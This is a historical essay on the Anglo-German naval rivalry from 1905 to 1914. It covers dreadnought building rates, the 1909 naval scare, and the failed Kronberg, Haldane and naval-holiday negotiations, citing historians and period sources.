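Britain laid down HMS *Dreadnought* in October 1905 and completed it fourteen months later. It carried ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships usually had four, and its turbines made it faster than any of them. Fisher also introduced the battlecruiser, and British yards began building three early in 1906. The British and German governments counted the two types together as the new capital ships.

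Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, argues that the new design made all earlier ones obsolete and erased Britain's existing advantage. Britain had the most to lose, since Emperor Wilhelm II quoted figures in 1908 that gave it 62 first-class battleships in 1909 to Germany's 24. British officials thought the 62 included a good deal of scrap, but nobody disputed that Britain had a large surplus. At the end of 1908, Britain had ten capital ships of the new design built or under construction, and Germany had nine.

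The older ships lost their value gradually. Grey told the Commons in March 1909 (Hansard, *Vote of Censure*) that they would still count for a good deal when the new ships stood at 16 to 13, for less at 24 to 21, and eventually for almost nothing. The surplus of older ships could therefore protect Britain for some years while it rebuilt its entire fleet. A critic in The Spectator (1909) complained that ministers who compared only dreadnoughts were hiding the true strength of the two navies.

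Dreadnoughts were also more expensive. Many German slips used for older battleships were too small for them. The German naval budget had been growing by about £1 million a year since 1898, but it rose from £13.9 million in 1907–08 to £17 million in 1908–09. The Navy Laws fixed the number of ships but not their price, so Tirpitz had to ask for more money to build the same fleet.

### The German amendments and the building rates

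The *Novelle* of 1906 had raised the planned number of large cruisers to 20 and allowed for heavier battleships. The *Novelle* of 1908 specified that those 20 cruisers would be battlecruisers, which raised the planned total of capital ships from 38 to 58. It also cut the service life of a battleship from 25 years to 20. Germany was now to lay down four capital ships a year from 1908 to 1911, up from three, and two a year from 1912 to 1917.

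The shorter service life had the more lasting effect. A fleet of 58 ships needs 2.3 new ones a year if each lasts 25 years, and 2.9 if each lasts 20. Tirpitz wanted 60 ships, which would need three a year at the shorter life. From 1918 the yards would then replace old ships at that rate indefinitely, and no Reichstag could legally stop them by withholding money. Sondhaus calls this Tirpitz's "Iron Budget". Tirpitz never meant to let the rate fall to two a year in 1912, and planned to ask for more ships then.

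Britain was building fewer capital ships than the four a year that Lord Cawdor, the last Conservative First Lord, had recommended. Many Liberals had promised in the election of January 1906 to spend less on arms and more on social reform, and the programme fell to three ships and then to two. Fisher saw no case for more than two in 1908–09, because Britain already had nine new capital ships built or building and Germany had only four. In November 1907 he told guests at the Lord Mayor's banquet, "Sleep quiet in your beds", and The Spectator reprinted the line to criticise him sixteen months later.

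The figures come from Sondhaus's list of ships. They leave out the *Blücher*, a German hybrid that the British counted as a battlecruiser.

| Programme | New British capital ships | New German capital ships |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |
| Paid for by Australia and New Zealand | 2 | – |
| Total | 27 | 17 |

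### The British offers of 1906 and 1907

In July 1906 the British government cut that year's planned battleships by a quarter, its ocean-going destroyers by 60 percent and its submarines by a third. *How Britain Strove for Peace* (Cook, 1914), a wartime pamphlet that blames Germany throughout, presents the cut as proof of good faith before the second peace conference at The Hague. The cut was not binding, and Parliament could have funded the dropped battleship a year later. Wilhelm told the British ambassador that he would send nobody to the conference if disarmament was on the agenda, because each state had to judge for itself how much force it needed. He had some reason not to see the cut as a concession to Germany, since the Liberals had promised their voters lower spending.

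Writing in *The Nation* on 2 March 1907, the prime minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, offered further reductions if other powers would make them too, and suggested that they might at least agree to a temporary truce. He did not think British supremacy stood in the way, writing that people throughout the world recognised British sea power as "non-aggressive, and innocent of designs" against the independence, trade or legitimate growth of other states. The Spectator's *The Hague Conference of the Future* (1907) quotes the passage.

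Crowe had recently argued that other countries would tolerate British supremacy as long as British policy served their interests. Campbell-Bannerman claimed, without this condition, that they did tolerate it, but the German response soon contradicted him. *Sir Campbell-Bannerman and Armament Limitation* (Te Aroha News, 1907) reported that German newspapers discussed his article in a "suspicious and hostile tone". By the end of April, according to a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, leading German politicians were accusing him of plotting their country's ruin under the pretext of reducing armaments. The Spectator concluded in October that events had "ruthlessly falsified" his prediction, and that Britain's position at sea blocked every such proposal.

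The charge of a plot was absurd, but the proposal understandably looked one-sided. By Sondhaus's dates, Britain had begun eight new capital ships when the article appeared, and Germany had begun none. A truce would have preserved Britain's surplus of old ships and given it a monopoly on the new ones. Campbell-Bannerman was probably sincere, but his proposal would also have made British supremacy permanent and cheaper.

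In April Chancellor Bülow told the Reichstag that Germany could not join a discussion that it considered "unpractical, even if it should not involve risks". The conference therefore did no more on armaments than repeat a resolution from 1899. Sir Edward Fry, the British delegate, offered to exchange naval estimates in advance with any other power. This would not have limited building, but would have given each side earlier and more official notice of the other's plans. The Spectator thought competent naval attachés would already have sent home most of the information, but that the offer at least showed that Britain was building in response to other powers. Some British Liberals thought a concession on the capture of private property at sea would win Germany over, though Grey later said the Germans had never hinted at this.

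### Metternich and Kronberg, 1908

The *Novelle* of 1908 made the matter more urgent. H. H. Asquith succeeded Campbell-Bannerman, who resigned in April. David Lloyd George, the new Chancellor of the Exchequer, wanted money for social reform. That summer he had several friendly conversations about the navies with Count Paul Wolff-Metternich, the German ambassador. In a July speech reported in Papers Past, Lloyd George came close to stating the German case. He said that Britain always claimed a two-power standard for its defence, while Germany had no such standard on land, though its army was its only protection against invasion.

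Lloyd George had no authority to promise a ratio, but the talks encouraged Bülow, who wanted a way out of an expensive competition. Wilhelm rejected any slowing of the programme "with great vigour", even to keep Britain from moving closer to France. Sondhaus thinks Metternich's reports misled Bülow about the chances of an agreement, because Asquith, Grey and other supporters of a big navy now dominated the Cabinet.

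On 11 August 1908 Edward VII visited Wilhelm at Kronberg, near Frankfurt. The King had brought a paper on naval spending, but Wilhelm did not ask to see it, and the King tactfully let the subject drop. Sir Charles Hardinge raised it after lunch. Hardinge's report, which a newspaper reprinted in 1925 (*The King and Kaiser*, Papers Past), gives the fullest account of any of these early exchanges.

Hardinge asked for a friendly discussion that would lead to slower shipbuilding. He said Britain would slow down once it saw visible proof that Germany had done so, without needing a written agreement or even a spoken promise. Otherwise the British government would have to ask Parliament for a large programme in 1909 and explain why. Wilhelm answered that the Reichstag had passed the German programme into law and that completing it was a point of national honour. He said he would "rather go to war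 than submit to such dictation". Hardinge objected that nobody had dictated anything, and Wilhelm agreed.

Wilhelm and Hardinge could not even agree on the size of the existing fleets. When Wilhelm said that Britain had 62 battleships, Hardinge replied that the figure must include every obsolete vessel still afloat in a British harbour. Wilhelm sent an aide for *Nauticus*, a German naval publication that contained the figure, and gave Hardinge a copy, but Hardinge still did not accept it. Hardinge later warned that within three or four years Germany would have at least as many dreadnoughts as Britain. Wilhelm blamed the British for starting the dreadnought race. He said that they had built the *Dreadnought* in secret, and that Fisher and the press had then boasted that it could sink the whole German navy, which led the German public to demand ships of the same kind. Hardinge conceded that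 building the *Dreadnought* "might in the first instance have been a tactical error".

At the meeting, Wilhelm said that Britain was free to build as it pleased and gave one assurance, that Germany would complete its 38 battleships and 20 cruisers by 1918 and then build only replacements. That assurance did not match what Tirpitz was planning for 1912. A German newspaper report, cabled abroad and available in Papers Past, gave a gentler account of the meeting, in which Hardinge announced a four-year British building plan and Wilhelm responded without animosity.

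Hardinge saw some use in the refusal because, he wrote, it offered "a complete justification" for whatever Britain decided to build. He thought the Germans had an unreasoning fear of appearing to give way to a foreign power, and newspaper reports support him on the fear itself. Within a week of the meeting, according to Papers Past, Conservative papers in Germany were declaring that their country could not even consider letting another power influence its armaments.

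### The scare of 1909

On the published timetable, Germany would have thirteen new capital ships by the spring of 1912. In autumn 1908 the Admiralty learned that the German navy had already promised two ships of the 1909 programme to shipyards, about six months early. If Germany was bringing whole programmes forward, it might finish an extra year's four ships by April 1912, for a total of seventeen. A second acceleration would raise the total to twenty-one. Britain had twelve built or building, and four more would bring it to sixteen.

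Reginald McKenna, the First Lord, had come to the Admiralty with a reputation for cutting naval budgets, but he now asked the Cabinet for six ships and then for eight. The Sea Lords signed a statement affirming that Germany was accelerating its shipbuilding, and let it be known that they would resign if ministers ignored it. Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, then President of the Board of Trade, insisted on four. On 24 February 1909 the Cabinet agreed to build four ships at once and four more, to be laid down by April 1910, if German building made them necessary.

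The public debate that began in March was far less careful. Asquith told the Commons that Germany might have 17 ships, and Arthur Balfour, the opposition leader, said 21. The Conservative politician George Wyndham supplied the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee on 17 March that Germany would have only 13, and not until late 1912. This might have calmed the British two months earlier, but he had left the rumour uncorrected while he waited to see what they would build.

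The opposition moved a vote of censure on 29 March, demanding immediate orders for all eight. Grey told the House that Germany had declared it would not accelerate, but he described this as a statement of intention that left the German government free to change its mind. Lord Robert Cecil replied that Britain should disregard any assurance that was not a binding contract. The government won by 218 votes, according to Papers Past's *The Navy*.

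In July the government asked for the other four ships anyway, and the Commons agreed by 280 votes to 98. By then Italy and Austria-Hungary were also planning dreadnoughts, which Sondhaus thinks contributed to the decision. The extra ships had been conditional on a German threat that had become less certain since February, but no minister wanted to be responsible for a shortage.

Germany actually had ten new capital ships in the spring of 1912. On Sondhaus's dates, Britain had completed fifteen by the end of March, not counting the four contingent ships, the first of which was ready only in April. The eight ships of 1909 greatly strengthened Britain's position in later years, but Britain would have been safe with the original four in the spring of 1912, when the danger was supposed to come.

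### What the Admiralty knew

Lloyd George dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip", and many historians later suspected that the navy had invented or inflated the threat. The best-known informant was H. H. Mulliner, the manager of a British ordnance firm that stood to profit from new orders. In *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, Seligmann examined the surviving records and found that the Admiralty distrusted Mulliner for this reason and had better sources.

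In October 1908 Captain Herbert Heath, the naval attaché in Berlin, confirmed a newspaper report of the early contracts, and he later reported that yards were collecting material. Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms firm Vickers, went to Germany to check. The Schichau yard at Danzig refused him entry, so he walked out over the ice in front of it and saw work under way on the keel of a large battleship. He also reported that Krupp, the main German maker of heavy guns, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909, about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year.

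Seligmann concludes from private letters that McKenna and the Sea Lords believed what they told the Cabinet. Fisher's own statements are less reliable, but he had accepted cuts in earlier years and now risked his support among ministers by refusing them. Seligmann and Epkenhans (2024) observe in *Surpassing the German Challenge* that historians have moved towards this view.

The facts about the contracts were correct, and Tirpitz admitted them in March 1909, but the British wrongly inferred that ships begun early would be finished early. German yards took 36 to 40 months to complete a large warship, because the Imperial Navy Office kept changing designs and the armour makers, who had a monopoly, delivered late. The British had seen the excellent factories but knew little about the delays. Their head of naval intelligence thought that Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year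 and complete each in two and a half to three years.

The Admiralty had also heard an innocent explanation at the start. The previous attaché, Philip Dumas, later recalled telling Fisher in August 1908 that the Germans were bringing their programme forward to give work to shipyards in a slump, and Fisher wrote almost the same thing in a letter to McKenna that month. Tirpitz gave a similar explanation in March 1909. He said that he had promised the contracts early to get a better price, and that Schichau had started work to avoid dismissing men. Sondhaus finds that only one German ship, the *Oldenburg*, was on the slip early, a month before the official date, and that Britain had begun one of its own battleships two months before Parliament approved the money.

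Seligmann regards the Admiralty's pessimism as prudent, since Tirpitz had just done something he had always denied doing. Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, wrote that what mattered was not what the Germans said they intended, "but what they can do when the need arises". This was a reasonable rule for a country that depended on its fleet, but a German who applied it to the Royal Navy would have had to disregard every British assurance since Campbell-Bannerman's article.

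Grey had proposed on 10 March that naval attachés be allowed to see the capital ships under construction in both countries, so that each government knew how far the other had got. This would not have limited the fleets, but it would have removed the uncertainty that caused the scare. Tirpitz refused, according to Sondhaus, because he wanted to hide the size and quality of his latest designs. His refusal left the British to guess how many ships he was building, and they overestimated the number.

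### Grey's argument that the two navies were not alike

Grey explained in the censure debate why Britain could not treat the German fleet as the equivalent of its own. "Our Navy to us is what their Army is to them," he said. He argued that a strong navy would give Germany more prestige, diplomatic influence and power to protect its trade, but that Germany could survive without one. However superior the British fleet became, it could not threaten German independence, because the British army was too small to do anything on German soil "unaided". If the German fleet became superior, the German army could cross the sea, and Britain's existence would be at stake. Hardinge had made the same argument to Wilhelm at Kronberg.

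Grey said openly that any agreement would have to rest on British naval superiority. He did not blame the German government for declining such an agreement, since its own public would accuse it of helping Britain to get its way. He also said that no country of Germany's standing would tolerate being isolated by its neighbours, and denied that Britain was trying to isolate Germany.

He also reported the German answer fairly. German officials said that they were building for their own needs, and would not build one more dreadnought if Britain built fifty or a hundred, or one fewer if Britain stopped altogether. Wilhelm had said at Kronberg that talk of invasion was "sheer nonsense", and that he directed German foreign policy and would never tolerate such a plan. The British argument was about Germany's capabilities, so an assurance about its intentions could not have satisfied Grey for longer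 than Wilhelm's reign.

Tirpitz had designed the German fleet against Britain since 1897, and in January 1909 he was privately proposing a fixed ratio between the two navies, so the claim that German building had nothing to do with Britain was untrue. But the word "unaided" was a weak point in Grey's argument, because British officers had been discussing joint operations with the French army since 1906. In a continental war, the British fleet could help the French and Russian armies by closing the sea to Germany, and those armies were capable of invading Germany. Grey had also said that a strong navy would give Germany more power to protect its trade. Without one, that trade depended largely on British restraint. Grey was right that Britain risked more from defeat at sea, but this did not mean that Germany's risk was small.

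### Disagreement in Berlin

Bülow had been looking for a compromise since the previous winter. On 18 December 1908 Grey told Metternich that the Cabinet had given preliminary approval to six ships, and that Britain might build fewer if Germany slowed down. A week later Bülow drafted a plan to lay down three ships a year from 1909 to 1914 and two a year from 1915 to 1917. Germany would still begin the 24 ships the law required by 1917, but it would start three of them later. Tirpitz called the idea a "humiliation".

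Under pressure from Bülow, Tirpitz made his own proposal in January 1909: for ten years, Germany would build no more than three capital ships a year and Britain no more than four. He told Bülow that the Liberals could not refuse. But the limit he offered as a concession would have let Germany build 27 new ships by 1917, three more than the law already provided.

Bülow was too weak politically to overrule him. In October 1908 the *Daily Telegraph* had published an interview in which Wilhelm said that most of his subjects disliked England. Bülow had failed to stop its publication, and the uproar weakened both Wilhelm and Bülow. In the Reichstag the Social Democrats opposed the naval increases, but nearly all the other parties voted for them.

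The eight British ships shook Tirpitz. In May 1909 he wrote to Admiral Georg von Müller, the head of the Emperor's naval cabinet, that the navy should "stick it out" and hope for relations to improve. At a conference in Berlin on 3 June, Tirpitz admitted that a ratio of four British ships to three German was unrealistic. Metternich suggested returning to a service life of 25 years for ships, which would have reduced the number of replacements without repealing the whole programme. Tirpitz objected that this would make the fleet obsolete and leave a new gap in building from 1918 to 1923. Müller said that the 1908 law was a matter of national honour. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who became Chancellor the next month, wanted to include the navy in wider talks with Britain.

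The men at the conference disagreed about whether the programme was worth the diplomatic damage, and the Emperor sided with those who thought it was. Metternich sometimes misjudged the British, as when he described their quarrel over whether to build four ships or eight as mere party politics, but he was right that they objected most to the pace of German building.

### Bethmann Hollweg's negotiations, 1909–1911

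Bethmann Hollweg told the British in August 1909 that he was ready to discuss the naval question as part of a general understanding. In October he offered to postpone the fourth ship in each of the 1910 and 1911 programmes to 1912 and 1913, without reducing the total. In return he wanted both countries to guarantee the existing frontiers in Europe, including Germany's possession of Alsace-Lorraine, which it had taken from France in 1871. In November he asked instead for each country to promise not to attack the other and to stay neutral if a third power did.

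The British thought Germany was offering a small, temporary naval concession in exchange for the end of their ententes. Cook explains that, under the neutrality formula, they thought Germany could easily arrange for Austria-Hungary to formally begin a war with Russia. Germany would then join its ally, France would have to support Russia, and Britain would be bound to stay neutral and unable to help France. The Germans, with France and Russia on their borders, saw British neutrality as the one thing Britain could offer that would make them safer. Grey wanted a naval agreement with no political conditions, which would have given Britain what it most wanted and left Germany facing the same three powers.

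Tirpitz meanwhile drafted naval terms that never reached London. In September 1909 he proposed that Britain cancel its four contingent ships, that Germany reduce its 1910 programme from four ships to two, and that Britain then build three ships a year to Germany's two until 1913. Ships paid for by the dominions would count towards the British quota. In April a new standard of 60 percent more capital ships than Germany had replaced the two-power standard, and the Admiralty was working to it by the end of the year. Sondhaus concludes that Tirpitz's ratio of 15 to 10 and the Admiralty's of 16 to 10 were so close that the difference alone would not have prevented an agreement.

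The September terms were further from the British standard than this suggests, because Tirpitz's ratio covered only future ships. Without the contingent four, Britain would have had sixteen ships from the programmes up to 1909–10 and Germany thirteen. Adding twelve British and eight German ships would have made the totals 28 to 21, the same four-to-three ratio that Tirpitz had called unrealistic in June. In November he offered sixteen new British ships to eleven German over five years and did not mention the dominions. If that left Britain free to keep the contingent four and the two dominion ships, the totals would have been 38 to 24, almost exactly the ratio the Admiralty wanted. Nobody in London had the chance to ask whether it did, because Bethmann Hollweg put forward his political proposal instead.

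Grey suspended the talks for the general election of January 1910. Sondhaus notes that the historian Zara Steiner regards the election as an excuse and thinks the Foreign Office had little wish to continue. By the time the talks resumed in the summer, the contingent ships were under construction.

In August 1910 the British dropped their demand that Germany reduce its naval programme. They offered to discuss slowing it temporarily, and proposed an agreement that Germany would not enlarge the programme and that the two navies would exchange information about ships under construction. The agreement would have fixed the German fleet at the size set in the 1908 law. Britain would also declare that none of its agreements with other countries was directed against Germany. In October the German government reasonably asked what Britain would undertake in return. Before it had an answer, Wilhelm told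 the British ambassador that he would never agree to bind Germany not to enlarge its programme.

Bethmann Hollweg told the Reichstag in March 1911 that controls on armaments were unworkable, because no country would weaken itself unless it was certain that its neighbour was not cheating. The problem of disarmament would remain insoluble, he said, "so long as men are men and States are States". In May his government withdrew the offer to slow construction, saying that the shipyards needed steady orders. It remained willing to discuss an exchange of information and a political agreement. In July a German warship arrived at the Moroccan port of Agadir in a new dispute with France, and the negotiations stopped.

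Cook blames Germany alone for these failures. The German government did refuse, delay and contradict itself more often than the British government did. But every British proposal would have left Britain superior at sea, and Britain offered little that Germany valued in exchange.

### Tirpitz's assumptions after five years

Tirpitz had expected the cost of the race to force the British to come to terms. The Liberals seemed especially likely to give in, since they had promised social reforms and were divided over the navy. Lloyd George paid for both pensions and battleships in his budget of April 1909, placing about three quarters of the new taxes on the richest tenth of the population. The House of Lords rejected the budget and provoked a constitutional crisis, but it passed a year later, and the naval estimates for 1910–11 exceeded £40 million. In Germany, the financial strain of the race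 helped to bring down the Chancellor, Bülow, who resigned after the Conservatives voted down his tax reform in June 1909.

He had also wanted to compete only on the number of ships. But as Seligmann points out, the British kept making their ships bigger, faster and better armed as well, so Germany had to pay more for each ship to keep up in quality.

By the spring of 1911 Britain had 27 new capital ships built or building and Germany had 17, or 63 percent of the British total. This was not far below the two thirds that Tirpitz had hoped for in 1900, but the risk theory also required heavy British losses and another navy ready to profit from them. In Lanchester's model, 27 ships that could all join the battle would destroy 17 and have about 21 left. No third navy had close to that many dreadnoughts, and France and Russia were no longer waiting for a British defeat.

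Germany was set to fall further behind after 1911. Its building rate was due to drop to two ships a year in 1912, while Britain was laying down five. If both had kept to those rates until 1917, Britain would have had 62 new capital ships and Germany 33. Tirpitz needed another amendment to prevent this, and German anger over Agadir helped him get one in 1912.

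## The Haldane mission and the naval holiday proposals, 1912–1914

French troops marched to Fez in Morocco in the spring of 1911, and the German government thought France was taking more than the powers had agreed at Algeciras. On 1 July the German gunboat *Panther* arrived at Agadir. Bethmann Hollweg gave the British no explanation for several weeks. On 21 July Lloyd George, until then one of the ministers friendliest to Germany, gave a speech in the City of London that Germans took as a warning that Britain would side with France. Germany eventually left Morocco to the French in return for territory in the Congo, and many Germans felt that Britain had humiliated them.

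### Agadir and the new amendment

Nobody had consulted Tirpitz about sending the gunboat to Agadir, and he thought it was a blunder. He recalls telling Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg that autumn that Germany had suffered a diplomatic defeat and had to answer it with a naval amendment, as Bismarck would have answered it with a military bill. Bethmann Hollweg took offence at the word "defeat" and feared that an amendment would lead to war. Tirpitz had already planned to ask for more ships in 1912, and Agadir gave him the public anger he needed to support the bill.

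The amendment was mainly meant to improve readiness. Each autumn the German fleet took in a new batch of conscripts, which left it hardly able to fight for part of the year. Tirpitz considered his request modest. He proposed to man a reserve squadron permanently, so that three squadrons would always be in service instead of two, and to build three extra battleships.

The Agadir crisis of 1911 gave the British a fear much like the German fear of a "Copenhagen", a surprise attack on the fleet in port. Maurer (2014) writes that British leaders worried that summer about a surprise German attack while their fleet was scattered among its peacetime bases. Winston Churchill became First Lord of the Admiralty in October with orders to prevent this. He later told the Commons that the stronger navy had to be ready at its average moment to meet an attack that the weaker one could make at its "selected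 moment" (Hansard, *Mr Churchill's Statement*). He privately calculated that if Germany kept 25 battleships in commission all year, Britain would need 40 available within twenty-four hours. German officers could see those 40 ships only as a force large enough to destroy their own fleet.

### Haldane in Berlin

Two businessmen arranged the next attempt at an agreement. Albert Ballin directed the Hamburg-America shipping line and knew Emperor Wilhelm II well, and Sir Ernest Cassel was a German-born financier in London with friends in the Cabinet. Röhl (2014), in *Doomed to failure*, credits them with the initiative, but the two governments had different ideas of who had asked for the talks. R. B. Haldane, the secretary for war, understood afterwards that the first message had come from the Emperor. In January 1912 Churchill and Lloyd George, with Grey's agreement, sent Cassel to Berlin with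 a short memorandum. It asked Germany to accept British superiority at sea and not to enlarge its naval programme, but to reduce it if possible. In return Britain would not obstruct German colonial expansion, and each country would declare that it would not join aggressive plans against the other.

Wilhelm took the approach as proof that his fleet had frightened the British. According to Röhl, Bethmann Hollweg told Wilhelm on 10 January that an agreement could divide Britain from its partners and bring Germany a great colonial empire made up of Portuguese and Dutch colonies and the Belgian Congo. The Chancellor therefore wanted the talks to succeed. By 7 February Wilhelm saw himself as the leader of a "United States of Europe". Tirpitz, the minister whose ships were under discussion, suspected a trick to stop his shipbuilding and had every reason to want the talks to fail.

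The British Cabinet sent Haldane because he knew Germany and could travel unofficially. On 8 February he told Bethmann Hollweg that Germany should not count on British neutrality if it attacked France, and that Britain would lay down two ships for each one Germany added to its programme. The next day he had lunch with Emperor Wilhelm, then discussed the navy with him and Tirpitz for nearly three hours. Tirpitz wanted an understanding that would also limit British building, and objected to the two-power standard. Haldane replied that both countries had to remain free.

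Haldane and the Germans could not agree on a naval ratio, so they decided to leave ships out of the agreement. The two governments would first settle their political and colonial questions. Wilhelm would then announce that the settlement had changed his wishes about the new naval law, and that Germany would delay the extra ships or spread them over a longer period. Haldane stressed that he had come only for exploratory talks. He left Berlin hopeful, but he was uneasy because he expected the Germans to insist on the law and had heard talk that Tirpitz might replace Bethmann Hollweg as Chancellor.

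Each side came away with a different idea of what the other had conceded. Tirpitz believed that Haldane wanted a concession mainly for appearances, and thought he had made it by giving up one of the three ships. Haldane had told his hosts that the world would laugh at an agreement followed by new shipbuilding, and he expected a fundamental change to the law. Wilhelm had also given him a copy of the bill, which he put in his pocket without reading and brought home. The Cabinet already knew about the extra battleships and the third squadron from Cassel, but the bill also provided for some 15,000 more officers and men and many more submarines and manned destroyers. Langhorne (1971), in *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914*, writes that the full text caused genuine shock at the Admiralty.

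From then on the British pressed for a smaller law, and the Germans replied that this depended on the political agreement.

### Neutrality and unprovoked attack

Bethmann Hollweg gave Haldane a draft treaty on 10 February. Under its main article, if either country became involved in a war, the other would "at least observe toward the power so entangled a benevolent neutrality", meaning that it would stay out but lean to that country's side. A later version limited this neutrality to wars in which the country involved could not be called the aggressor. On 14 March Grey offered a different text, under which Britain would "make no unprovoked attack upon Germany and pursue no aggressive policy towards her". It also declared that aggression against Germany formed no part of any treaty or combination to which Britain belonged. Metternich, the German ambassador, asked Grey to add that Britain would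 remain neutral if war was "forced upon Germany", and Grey refused.

Metternich's addition revived the British objection of 1909. If Germany joined Austria-Hungary in a war with Russia, it would say that the war had been forced upon it, and Britain would have to stand by while Germany defeated France and perhaps took the Channel ports. Grey's text would not have kept Britain out of such a war, because Britain could always have denied that an attack made to help a friend was unprovoked. But this was the war Germany feared, and its government answered that civilised states already owed one another the assurance Grey was offering.

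The German draft was also less equal than it looked. It exempted duties under existing agreements, so Germany could have gone on supporting its ally Austria-Hungary. Britain had no alliance with France and would have had to abandon it, and another article prevented Britain from making a new treaty to correct this.

On 18 March Bethmann Hollweg telegraphed Metternich that the British wording was "worthless to our purpose". Langhorne regards the wording as a very real concession and as close to neutrality as the British government would go. It answered the German charge of encirclement, at least on paper, but did nothing for a general staff planning a war on two fronts. The German offer had a similar defect for the Admiralty, because even in return for absolute neutrality Germany would have changed only the new law and left its existing fleet as it was.

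Some British officials were relieved. Sir Arthur Nicolson, who had succeeded Hardinge as the senior official in Grey's Foreign Office, feared that any formula would offend Russia and France. In a letter of July 1912 that Langhorne prints, Nicolson wrote that all his efforts now went into "preventing any understanding being arrived at". German suspicions that nobody in London wanted a settlement were correct about Nicolson, though not about Haldane and Lloyd George.

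### The luxury speech

On 9 February, while Haldane was with the Emperor, Churchill spoke in Glasgow. He had read on his way north that Wilhelm had announced army and navy bills to the Reichstag, and he wanted to answer. In the sentence that Germans remembered, which appears in the text at the Churchill Archives Centre, he called the British navy a necessity and the German navy "more in the nature of a luxury". Naval power, he said, was "existence to us" and "expansion to them". He argued that a defeat at sea would destroy the British empire, while Germany had been a great power before it owned a single ship.

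Grey had made nearly the same argument in 1909 without causing much offence. Churchill's wording caused more because "Luxusflotte" suggested an extravagance in German, and people repeated the word angrily across the country. According to a cabled report headed *Naval Supremacy*, *The Times* praised the speech but thought the word unwise, since the Germans had sea trade to protect. Churchill had claimed that the British fleet could not menace "a single Continental hamlet", but he had not mentioned ports.

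Churchill also made a threat that Grey had not. He said that as competition grew, Britain would increase its ratio of superiority as well as its number of ships, so that rivals who made a greater effort would end up further behind. His Cabinet colleagues were annoyed until Haldane returned and told them that he had used almost the same arguments in Berlin and had read parts of the speech aloud to Wilhelm and Tirpitz. The speech probably did not wreck the mission, since no choice of words could have resolved the two governments' disagreement about neutrality.

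### The law of 1912 and the British answer

The new *Novelle* went ahead with two extra battleships instead of three. When Churchill described it to the Commons in July, in a debate Hansard printed as *Additional Number of Men and Boys*, he spoke mostly about readiness. He said the active German fleet would grow from 17 battleships to 25, from four large cruisers to eight, and from 12 small cruisers to 18, and would be far easier to use in winter.

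Churchill had already set out his response in March, before the law was public. In the speech printed in Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1912-13*, he announced that the Admiralty was building 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany, a standard it had followed privately for some years. Britain would add two ships for each one that Germany added to its law.

| German plan for the six years from 1912 | German capital ships | British reply | British ships per 10 German |
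|---|---|---|---|
| Law before the amendment | 12 | 21 | 17.5 |
| With two extra ships (the law as passed) | 14 | 25 | 17.9 |
| With three extra ships | 15 | 27 | 18.0 |

The ship that Tirpitz gave up thus removed two ships from the British forecast, and this was the only naval result of Haldane's journey.

Churchill warned the House not to treat 16 to 10 as a permanent standard. It was enough only because Britain had so many good battleships from before the *Dreadnought*, and as these lost their value the ratio for new ships would have to rise. He also answered the risk theory, though he did not name it. He said that people compared navies by percentages in peacetime, but that in war what mattered was the number of ships left after losses. If two fleets destroyed each other ship for ship, only the larger would have any left. If every dreadnought in the world sank that night, he argued, British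 superiority would be greater than before because of the older ships in reserve. Tirpitz had expected the thought of such losses to frighten a British government, but Churchill told Parliament that they would lead, "albeit by a ghastly road", to certain victory. Since the ententes, there was also no third navy waiting to attack the surviving British ships.

The Admiralty also withdrew its battleships from Malta so that their trained crews could strengthen the fleet in home waters. France concentrated its own heavy ships in the Mediterranean, and in August the Cabinet approved talks between the two naval staffs. Churchill warned Grey and Asquith that France might later claim to have left its northern coast undefended because it relied on Britain. The two governments agreed in writing that the talks bound neither to fight. Tirpitz's theory had depended on British ships being scattered and France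 being unfriendly to Britain, but his 1912 amendment led Britain to concentrate its fleet further and made France more useful to the British navy.

### Three offers of a holiday

Churchill first proposed a naval holiday in his speech of 18 March 1912, the day on which Bethmann Hollweg rejected Grey's formula. Using 1913 as his example, he said that Germany would probably begin three capital ships and Britain would reply with five. If Germany began none, Britain would begin none either, and the Germans would save between £6 million and £7 million. They would also prevent five British ships from being built, more than Churchill thought they could hope to sink in "a brilliant naval action". The plan needed no treaty, because each government could watch what the other did.

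The Emperor replied courteously through Cassel that such arrangements were possible only between allies. Maurer reports that in private he called the speech arrogant, and Bethmann Hollweg called Churchill a "firebrand past praying for". German newspapers were less united. According to *Naval Policy* (Star, Christchurch, 1912), the *Kölnische Zeitung* said that official circles did not regard the speech as a challenge. The *Tageblatt* blamed Tirpitz for keeping the Chancellor's desire for an understanding out of the navy bill.

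Churchill proposed a naval holiday again on 26 March 1913. The Reichstag had already approved the German ships for 1913, so he suggested a pause in 1914, or in 1915 if that was too soon. Britain was due to begin four ships in 1914 and Germany two. This time he appealed to every naval power. He argued that a ship was worth only as much as its advantage over the ships it might meet, so a 30-knot fleet facing a 27-knot fleet was no better off than a 20-knot fleet facing a 17-knot one, though it might cost twice as much. A twelve-month pause by every power would therefore leave none of them weaker. He admitted that the two governments would have to take account of the French, Russian, Austrian and Italian programmes, but thought that Britain and Germany together could manage this.

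Bethmann Hollweg was polite in public. According to the Auckland Star, he told the Reichstag on 7 April that experts saw obstacles, but that the mere possibility of such a proposal was a great step forward, and that Germany would wait for concrete terms. Behind the scenes, his government was trying to keep Britain from offering any. Maurer writes that Berlin instructed its new ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, to tell Grey privately that it did not want to hear the proposal in public again. Tirpitz sent word through the naval attaché that Churchill could now only damage "the tender plant of a German-English détente".

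Churchill made the third proposal at Manchester on 18 October 1913. The terms were again four British ships against two German ones, and he estimated the savings over three years at £12 million for Britain and £6 million for Germany. The British ambassador in Berlin, Sir Edward Goschen, reported almost universal disapproval in the press. Count Ernst von Reventlow, a nationalist editor, suggested that Churchill take a holiday from making speeches. In February 1914 Tirpitz told the Reichstag's budget committee that he knew of the offer only from the newspapers, and that Germany would reject it even if Britain made it officially.

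### Tirpitz and the ratio of 16 to 10

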